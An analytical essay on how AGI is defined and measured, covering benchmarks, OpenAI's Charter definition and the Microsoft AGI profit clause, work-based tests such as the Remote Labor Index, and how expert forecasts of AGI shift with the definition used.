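It is hard to say which of these tests Astra passed, because most of them have no pass mark. A test of computer use, for example, sets no passing score for AGI, so it is unclear whether 72.6% is enough. An exception is a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who agreed in advance that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Their threshold may be arbitrary, but both sides would know when a system had met it.

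The comparison also raises the question of what counts as one system. Around the time of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. As the AGI Society says, a company's models can together have an ability that no single one of them has. This would be less of an objection under Kilov's archipelago if the company connected the models and sold them as one product.

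Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only some aspects of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

### Dropping the label

Some researchers would rather stop using the term "AGI". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) called it "not very useful". The paper argued that AI systems gain different abilities at different times, so there is no clear point at which a system becomes an AGI. A system might threaten national security and still not qualify because it couldn't fold clothes. The paper recommended that governments instead watch for three abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research without human help.

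Seven months later, Hendrycks led the group that set the threshold for AGI at 100 points. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the later paper also distinguishes AGI from more specific kinds of AI, such as one that could engineer a pandemic, and says these may arrive before or after AGI.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects some of the competing definitions. Marcus's definition requires flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar require a system to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest people, which is close to what Morris and colleagues call superintelligence. A system could meet Marcus's definition many years before it met Suleyman and Bhaskar's.

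By Bridgman's rule, each way of measuring AGI defines its own concept, and the concepts share only a name. Physicists can use one word for length because their methods give nearly the same result wherever they overlap, as when a surveyor measures a field with a tape and then by angles. Methods for measuring AGI give different results even for the same model. GPT-5 scored 57% on one and 24% on another. This discrepancy is the best argument for dropping the label "AGI", at least until the methods start to give similar results.

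Dropping the term "AGI" would end the argument about the word, but testers would still have to infer abilities from outputs. A model could pass a written exam in virology, for example, and still be of little help in a laboratory. Expertise in virology is easier to infer than general intelligence, because virologists can list most of what their work involves and check whether the exam covers it.

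## What happens when AGI is defined by money or by work done?

If a definition of AGI depends on profit, a system can become an AGI, or stop being one, without changing. Definitions based on work have a milder form of this problem, but they have an advantage over most benchmarks because they use tasks that people already pay for. OpenAI has used both kinds of definition. For nearly seven years, its agreements with Microsoft, an early and very large investor, made a great deal of money depend on when AGI arrived.

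### "Most economically valuable work"

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". It promised that if another careful, safety-minded project came close to building such systems first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

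The definition is harder to check against employment statistics than it sounds, because "most" is ambiguous. An economy might have 60 carers and builders who earn $30,000 each and 40 office workers who earn $90,000 each. A system that outperforms all the office workers but can't do physical work would cover 40% of the jobs and 67% of the wages. It would be an AGI if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to jobs.

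Work also loses economic value once a machine can do it cheaply. Companies used to pay people to do arithmetic by hand, and nobody would now call that economically valuable work. If the definition always refers to the current economy, each job stops counting soon after machines take it over, and a system might never be able to do most of the jobs that still count. A fixed list of jobs from a particular year would avoid this.

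People also change the definition when they repeat it. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, gives OpenAI's public definition as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. That version leaves out physical work and requires a system only to match people, which makes AGI much easier to reach.

### The Microsoft clause

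In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company that capped investors' returns (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later. In an announcement written by Greg Brockman, OpenAI (2019) said it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman described an AGI as able to master a field "to the world-expert level", and to master more fields than any one person. A system that gave brilliant scientific advice but couldn't drive a van or run a shop might meet this description without meeting the Charter's definition.

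By 2023 OpenAI had left it to the nonprofit's board, whose six members included Brockman and Sam Altman, to decide when the company had attained AGI. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI once the board made that decision. OpenAI therefore had an incentive to declare AGI early and keep its best systems from Microsoft, which would benefit from a late declaration or none. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide such a thing. He saw no legal obstacle, although he thought it could lead to a "big dispute".

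In *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, Landymore writes that some Microsoft executives never wanted the clause and thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but that Microsoft was so far behind in AI in 2019 that it agreed.

### The $100 billion threshold

Microsoft and OpenAI added a financial threshold for AGI when Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023. The threshold became public in December 2024, when The Information reported on documents OpenAI had given investors. According to the report, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

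This is a bizarre definition of intelligence, but it makes sense as a term in an investment agreement. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, so it would owe them nothing more once they reached the cap. That was a natural point for Microsoft's special rights to end.

Microsoft's target return of $92 billion made up most of the $100 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents that came out in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, so its target was about seven times that amount. California Insider adds that the target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had met it. Four such increases would roughly double the target, to $191 billion before inflation.

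The AGI threshold seems to have risen along with this target. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, written during negotiations in 2025, puts Microsoft's part of the threshold at $92 billion in 2023 and reports that it had since risen. A system that barely qualified as an AGI one year could therefore have failed to qualify a few years later because of a rule about returns on capital.

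OpenAI probably didn't have to earn the profits before declaring AGI, though published accounts disagree. The Decoder's 2025 article describes a test called "Sufficient AGI", which required only that the board judge OpenAI's AI capable of generating the profits. This matches the wording that Willison quotes. On this reading, OpenAI could have declared AGI based on a forecast, and Microsoft's main protection was that it had to approve the forecasting method. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, from the time of the first reports, says instead that the systems had to generate the profits. It adds that OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so under that requirement AGI could not arrive for many years, which suited Microsoft.

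During the 2025 negotiations, each company favoured a test that suited it. According to Landymore, OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one profession, so this would have been a narrow basis for claiming general intelligence. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real test would be whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. Nadella's test would be hard to pass by a trick, but growth that fast might come decades after the system that caused it, or never, and Microsoft would have kept its rights in the meantime.

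Microsoft had a second reason to prefer a demanding definition. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft's contract barred it from developing its own AGI until 2030. A more demanding definition would let Microsoft build more without breaking the agreement.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced terms that no longer mentioned AGI. The two agreements compare as follows:

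| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended |
| Sale of access to OpenAI's models for developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total limit |
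| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if that came first | No change announced |

Under the October terms, OpenAI still had a strong reason to declare AGI early. It was sending Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, and a verified AGI would have ended those payments. Microsoft had much less to fear than before, because it would keep the models until 2032 and owned about 27% of OpenAI. It could also now develop AGI itself, with limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declared AGI. Nolan counts the panel as a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one high-performing model.

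However, neither company said what the panel would look for. A week after the announcement, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the lack of a clear definition, a list of criteria or any indication of who would be on the panel. Independent experts can stop a company from judging its own case, but they can't check a claim against a standard that nobody has given them. The panel would have had to choose a standard itself, and that choice would have decided who got the money.

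Reuters reports that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft continued as before. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same". They wanted to reassure people about the terms because OpenAI had just announced new investors, including Amazon. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that some of Amazon's money could depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI. If so, OpenAI had a second reason to declare AGI early. At about the same time, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop at AGI, because AGI was a "near-term thing".

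Reuters compares the clause to early catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of a hurricane or flood to investors. Vague wording in those early bonds led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a hurricane in 2008. Newer bonds tend to use a trigger that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. But a storm can flood a city without reaching the wind speed in the bond. A contract about AGI involves the same trade-off, because the figures that are easiest to check, such as profit, may have little to do with general intelligence.

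The April 2026 terms removed the problem by making OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as meaning that the AGI clause is no longer in force, which seems right because nothing in the new terms depends on AGI. That month OpenAI also published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as less focused on AGI than the Charter.

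Brockman relied on the change when he launched GPT-6 Astra in September. According to the news report that Siegler quotes, he was asked whether he was formally declaring AGI and said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. By then OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. If the October 2025 terms had still applied, a verified AGI could have saved the company roughly $10 billion a year, and Microsoft would have examined Brockman's words closely. Without the clause, OpenAI has one less motive to exaggerate, but nobody outside the company is responsible for checking the claim.

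### Why the same model can pass or fail

Profit depends partly on what a system can do, but also on what customers will pay, what rivals charge and what the system costs to run. Suppose a company sells a model's work by the task, and the model counts as an AGI once it has made $100 billion in total profit. The figures in the table are invented, and the model is the same in every row.

| Situation | Tasks a year | Price | Cost | Profit a year | Years to $100 billion |
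|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 billion | $2.00 | $1.00 | $20 billion | 5 |
| A rival releases an equally good model | 20 billion | $1.20 | $1.00 | $4 billion | 25 |
| Chips become cheaper | 20 billion | $2.00 | $0.50 | $30 billion | 3.3 |
| Half the customers wait for a regulator | 10 billion | $2.00 | $1.00 | $10 billion | 10 |

The second row has the strangest result. If several companies build equally capable systems at the same time, competition can keep all of them below the threshold, even though more people than ever are using such systems. The first AGI could fail to qualify because another company built a similar system soon after.

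A narrow system can also earn a lot of money. Software that only predicts which ads people will click has helped Google and Meta earn far more than $100 billion, and no one thinks it is an AGI.

The wording based only on what OpenAI's systems were *capable* of earning can be applied before the money is earned, but it replaces a measurement with a forecast that depends on an assumed price, cost and number of customers. Two honest forecasters could easily disagree by a factor of five about the same model, as in the first two rows.

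OpenAI's 2026 accounts show how much even actual revenue figures depend on the accounting method. In September, news reports widely put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $70 billion. The following month, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the figure was about $50 billion. The higher figure counted sales through partners in full. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model and OpenAI receives $20 of it, one method records $100 and the other $20. If a definition of AGI set the threshold at $60 billion in annualised revenue, OpenAI would meet it under the first method but not the second.

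A profit threshold avoids this problem because the partner's share is deducted as a cost, but someone still has to decide which other costs to count. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means it spent nearly $21 billion. An AI company's costs include research and training for models that it will sell later. The current models lose a great deal of money if you charge those costs to them, but they may well be profitable if you count only the cost of running them.

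OpenAI released Astra in that quarter. The loss is not evidence that Astra was less capable than the models OpenAI sold a year earlier, when its losses were smaller.

### The case for economic criteria

The best argument for economic criteria is that the economy provides a rough version of an agreed, weighted list of tasks to sample from, which AGI testers otherwise lack. Employment records list what people do at work, and hours or wages suggest how much each kind of work should count. These weights are open to criticism, since they give no value to a parent looking after a child. But no benchmark designer chose the tasks because they were easy to mark.

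It is also hard to do paid work from memory. Suppose an architect's client wants a house on a steep plot with a tree that has to stay. A model may have seen millions of floor plans, but it can't have stored the plan for this plot, and the client will notice if the design doesn't leave room for the tree. A model that relied on an accidental clue, like the rulers in the photographs of skin lesions, would eventually produce work that customers sent back.

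Finally, economic criteria measure what many people want to know. A government planning its tax revenue or a teenager choosing a trade needs to know what work machines will do and how soon. It matters little to either whether the machines reason as people do. Morris and colleagues defended capability-based definitions for a similar reason.

These arguments support tests of work much better than they support counting revenue. Customers buy what a model does well and still hire people for the rest. A company's revenue can therefore grow quickly while its model remains very bad at half of all jobs, and its accounts don't record the jobs that nobody gave the model. To avoid a version of Shieber's "cooked demo", a tester has to choose the work before knowing which parts of it the model can do.

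### Tests of the work itself

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). The test measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. This score can rise gradually, so people can track progress without agreeing on when AGI arrived.

A thousand separate machines for a thousand jobs could get a high score on Nilsson's test, as Kilov's archipelago of experts would. Nilsson thought this was the wrong approach and argued for general systems that people could teach to do any of these jobs, much as they train a new employee. Measuring how much teaching a system needed for each job would bring his employment test closer to Chollet's idea of dividing skill by preparation.

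Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now works for Microsoft, proposed a test in 2023 in which an AI gets $100,000 and must make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It would have to find a product, deal with manufacturers, write the advertising and handle the customers, with only occasional approval from a person. Suleyman presented this as a test for "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI.

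The test covers many skills at once and leaves little room for memorised answers, but a single success could be luck. A gambler who plays fair games with $100,000 has a one in ten chance of reaching $1 million before going broke, without any skill. If a developer ran the test on a hundred copies of a model and announced only the best result, that result would be almost worthless as evidence. Five successes in five attempts would be much stronger evidence, since the gambler would have only a one in 100,000 chance of matching them. The result also depends on other sellers. If a thousand copies of a very capable model all tried to sell the same product, they would ruin one another's profits.

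The Remote Labor Index avoids both problems by scoring the work instead of the money. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), collected projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and gave the same projects to AI agents. An agent succeeds if its result is judged at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

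Anthropic reports a score of about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model Brockman linked to the start of the AGI era. That is eight times the best score of a year earlier, but it is far from "most" of the projects, and the Charter requires a system to outperform people, not just equal them. Freelance projects are only part of economically valuable work and leave out nearly all manual work, so including the rest would probably lower the score. On this evidence, neither Astra nor Fable 5.2 met OpenAI's definition.

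The index can also help to explain why profits are such an erratic guide to ability. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an agent attempts it for $20, and the client spends $100 of time checking the agent's work. If the work isn't good enough, the client hires the freelancer after all. Over 100 projects, this is how much the client would gain or lose by trying the agent first:

- With a success rate of 2.5%, the client loses $10,750.
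- With a success rate of 21%, the client loses $1,500.
- With a success rate of 41.3%, the client saves $8,650.

The client breaks even when the agent succeeds 24% of the time. A sensible client would pay nothing for an agent below that rate, however quickly it was improving, but would have a reason to use one above that rate for every project. If checking the work cost only $50 of the client's time, the break-even rate would be 14%, and an agent that succeeded 21% of the time would be worth hiring. Sales could therefore stay close to zero during years of steady progress, then rise suddenly after a small improvement in the model or after someone found a quicker way to check its work.

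Even a very high score on the index would leave out much of what an employer pays for. A freelance project comes with a brief and ends when the client accepts the files, whereas an employee often has to work out what needs doing, find the colleague who knows why the last attempt failed, and remember what everyone agreed months earlier. Nilsson's test would include all of this because it measures whether a machine can do the job, but it would take months to run and the employer would have to let the machine try.

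## How far do AGI forecasts depend on the definition?

People who forecast AGI for 2028 and for 2050 may disagree about how fast AI will improve, or they may just mean different things by "AGI". In the clearest measured case, changing the definition moved the median date by 69 years, although the two definitions described almost the same machines.

### Every task or every job

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked a separate group of 774 about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined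 forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

Jobs should be automatable no later than tasks, because a machine that can do every task in a surgeon's day can do the surgeon's job, yet the forecasts put the jobs later. The groups were random, so differences between the people in them are unlikely to explain the gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey the 50% date for full automation was 122 years away. In all three surveys up to 2023, that date came more than sixty years after the one for high-level machine intelligence.

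Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the first group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain the gap only if researchers thought it quite likely that a disruption would hold AI back for decades. The second group had also just estimated dates for the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem further off than the phrase "every task" does. People may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" and of work at a computer when they read "task".

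The last suggestion is that respondents answered as if they had been asked about adoption. The instructions in both definitions were to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) miss this distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, when they say the full-automation estimate requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. If people writing a report about definitions of AGI could make this mistake, some respondents in the middle of a long survey probably did too.

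Forecasts also depended on how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents to name the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was to happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group 34 years away.

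News reports often give only the 2047 date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling makes sense if both groups were imagining the same event and gave different answers because of the wording. If the second group was imagining something else, such as robots actually at work in every hospital, the pooled range mixes forecasts of two events and is not a forecast of either.

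### Metaculus's two questions

Forecasting websites try to avoid such misunderstandings by publishing detailed rules for settling each question. For Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a single system has to pass four tests, all of which a typical university-educated person could manage:

- A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. As *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains, the judges would have to take the human for the machine.
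- At least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to that require some knowledge of the world.
- A score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- Exploring all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus also runs a stricter question. Its Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio. The system must also average 90% on MMLU with no subject below 75%, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Leading models have averaged over 90% on MMLU since 2024, but a model can't assemble the car without a robot to control.

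Models met some of the weaker question's criteria long ago, if its detailed conditions are ignored. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the required 75th percentile. But the rules also require that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the public Internet has almost certainly seen more than that, and its developer is unlikely to publish the count. The limit was a sensible attempt to control for practice, but it may have made the criterion impossible to check.

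The Turing test is also in dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its five-minute games, but they were not experts at exposing machines, and the Loebner contest has not taken place since 2019. The video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, is a different kind of obstacle, because a developer whose model can solve research problems in mathematics has little reason to work on a forty-year-old game. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a betting market on the same subject, one trader bet against because of the game and the requirement for a single unified system.

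When that market opened, the Metaculus median for the weaker question was October 18, 2025. It later moved to February 7, 2027, and then to April 16, 2027, with a quarter of the probability after May 2030. The expected date therefore slipped by about eighteen months while models improved at nearly everything. This was probably because forecasters had to think harder about who would run these four tests as October 2025 approached, rather than because they had become more pessimistic about AI. The trend was different for the stricter question. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for Metaculus's weak and strong AGI questions had fallen from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even with the robot test.

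Under Metaculus's (2023) rules, a "confident credible statement by its developers" that a system meets the criteria is enough to settle the weaker question. If anyone contests it, the question's author and two experts chosen by the author vote. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era would not count because he didn't mention any criteria. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, still listed the question as pending on September 4, the day after Astra's release.

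### What the forecasters of late 2026 are forecasting

By the autumn of 2026, several prominent forecasts put AGI only one to three years away. In November, Digg reported that Shane Legg had provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Legg uses this term for an agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks we typically expect of people. "Full AGI" is his term for one that could match the whole range of human thought, including its most exceptional achievements. In October, The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean something close to Legg's full AGI.

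The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several narrower milestones instead of one date for AGI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world and have no AI. They define Top-Expert-Dominating AI as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

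| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | An agent that can do the mental tasks we expect of typical people | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

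The forecasts in the first and last rows are roughly similar, but the forecasters may still disagree about progress. A system that beats top experts at virtually everything can also do what a typical person can, so nobody should think Top-Expert-Dominating AI more likely than Minimal AGI by the same date. Someone who gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 65% chance before 2028 must therefore give Minimal AGI at least 65%, and probably a good deal more, so they expect faster progress than Legg does. If they gave it 35% instead, they could agree with Legg about everything.

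Hassabis's forecast is later than Legg's, but his definition of AGI is harder to meet, so the two may agree about how fast AI is improving. It's hard to be sure because "two to three years" has no stated probability.

Lifland and colleagues' forecasts are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The forecasts rely heavily on this rough estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is still a reason to change one's beliefs about progress, and the definitions stayed the same.

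### Dividing a gap in two

To work out how much of a disagreement is due to the definition, you need each forecaster's date under both definitions. Legg's and Hassabis's headline forecasts don't provide this, but two of the surveys do. These are the years by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
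| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

A newspaper that used the jobs question from 2022 could report that experts expect human-level AI in 2164, while one that used the tasks question from 2023 could report 2047, which is 117 years earlier.

The 2023 survey's date for tasks, 2047, is 117 years earlier than the 2022 survey's date for jobs, 2164. How much of that difference the definition accounts for depends on whether the definition or the survey is changed first. Within the 2022 survey, switching from jobs to tasks brings the date forward 104 years, to 2060, and moving to the 2023 survey brings it forward another 13. If the survey is changed first, the date for jobs comes forward 48 years, to 2116, and switching to tasks accounts for the other 69.

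Neither order is more correct, so the natural thing to do is take the average. That attributes 86.5 years, or 74% of the gap, to the definition and 30.5 years to what happened between the surveys. The order matters because researchers' expectations moved so much more for jobs than for tasks, which means that the two parts aren't really independent. Someone who expects slow progress will also expect a long wait between an easy milestone and a hard one. (The 30.5 years may also include some effect of inviting more researchers in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found no sign of a notable one.)

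Other disagreements depend less on definitions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked US adults and Anthropic's staff the same questions. They found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Any differences in what people think deserves a Nobel Prize can hardly explain a gap of 52 percentage points. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. This gap is harder to interpret because respondents were answering about different jobs, and a plumber's work is not a programmer's.

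Forecasts also shift when people change their minds about a fixed milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, with no change in the definition. An Automated Coder has arrived when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

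Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. They note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### Todd's scorecard

Even if all forecasters defined their terms the same way, their forecasts could still be badly wrong. In October, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Many came from a panel that asks computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public for numerical forecasts every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

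Todd found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months. He himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% that September.

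Researchers' most striking error was about a milestone that had little ambiguity. In December 2024, a survey asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The 28-year error is smaller than the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs, but it is large enough to show that better definitions would not have made these researchers good forecasters. In the 2023 survey, the jobs that researchers most often named as among the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics.

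Todd's revenue result calls for more caution. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd says they had reached $100 billion by July. He puts Anthropic at about $65 billion in September. OpenAI's figure for that month was widely reported as $70 billion, but Axios corrected it to about $50 billion to account for sales through partners.

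With the corrected figure, the two companies had about $115 billion in September, still well above $90 billion. But Anthropic counts partner sales in full, so this total mixes two methods. Taking out the partners' share reduced OpenAI's figure by 29%. If it also reduced Anthropic's by 29%, Anthropic would have had about $46 billion and the two together about $96 billion. The forecast would be about right or too high only if partners accounted for more than 38% of Anthropic's figure. That is possible, since Anthropic sells a lot through cloud companies, but Todd's conclusion probably still holds. The July date is less certain, because the total was closer to the threshold and may also have mixed the two methods.

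*AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in revenue in September 2026. OpenAI beat that under either method, and so did Anthropic, unless partners' share of its figure was above 42%. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks far too high.

Other scorecards show better results for forecasters or worse results for AI companies. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for several benchmarks were close. Forecasters predicted a top score of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the best model had 40.7%. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity. So Todd's "almost everyone" seems too strong for forecasts about the next year. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by September 2026, and only the prediction that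 an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The Ledger and Todd don't contradict each other, because they chose different forecasts. The Ledger looks for the most prominent public predictions, which tend to be bold, while Todd relied mainly on panels that gave numbers for dozens of less prominent questions. Overconfidence seems common in both groups. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right.

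### Moving the goalposts

People who revise their definition of AGI can also make their forecasts look better or worse than they were. Someone who makes the definition stricter every year can keep saying that AGI is ten years away, even if AI has improved exactly as fast as they expected. Loosening the definition can let them claim that AGI arrived when they predicted.

According to Musser, AI researchers used to redraw the line between machine and human intelligence after each advance, from programs that beat people at chess and Go to the first chatbots, to keep the two apart. Musser writes that the leading AI companies have more recently been trying to erase that line.

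It is sometimes fair to add requirements after a machine passes a test. Many people once thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess well. When Deep Blue beat the world champion, they had good reason to drop that test, because they could point to many other things that Deep Blue couldn't do. Adding a requirement is suspicious when someone accepts a test in advance, sees a machine pass, and then can't name anything important that the machine fails at.

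It can also be reasonable to adopt a less demanding definition. If an AI system could do every office job, few people would insist that it also build a model car to count as AGI. But OpenAI stood to gain from a less demanding definition while its contract with Microsoft depended on AGI. A company that changes its definition should say how its newest model does under the old one. Astra, for example, still falls short of the Charter's definition.

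Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares approaching AGI to driving to a region with vague borders. The passengers can agree on the route and roughly how long the drive will take while they are far away, but they start to argue about whether they have already arrived as they get close.

The definition of AGI matters more to a forecast as AGI gets closer. Suppose the easiest and hardest sensible definitions will be met five years apart. If the easiest will be met in 40 years, the forecasts are 40 and 45 years, and no government would plan differently for one than for the other. If it will be met in one year, the forecasts are one and six years. Two years after that, two people who agree about all past and future events would still disagree about AGI if they used different definitions. One would say it arrived last year, and the other would say it is four years away.

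The comparison assumes that the region is small relative to the distance to it. The 2023 survey didn't fit this assumption, since its two dates were 24 and 93 years away. But the researchers surveyed may not have thought much about the border, since they had little reason to a few years ago. Whether a forecast for 2028 comes true could now easily depend on Legg's distinction between minimal and full AGI, which would have seemed fussy in 2010.

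### Questions that someone can settle

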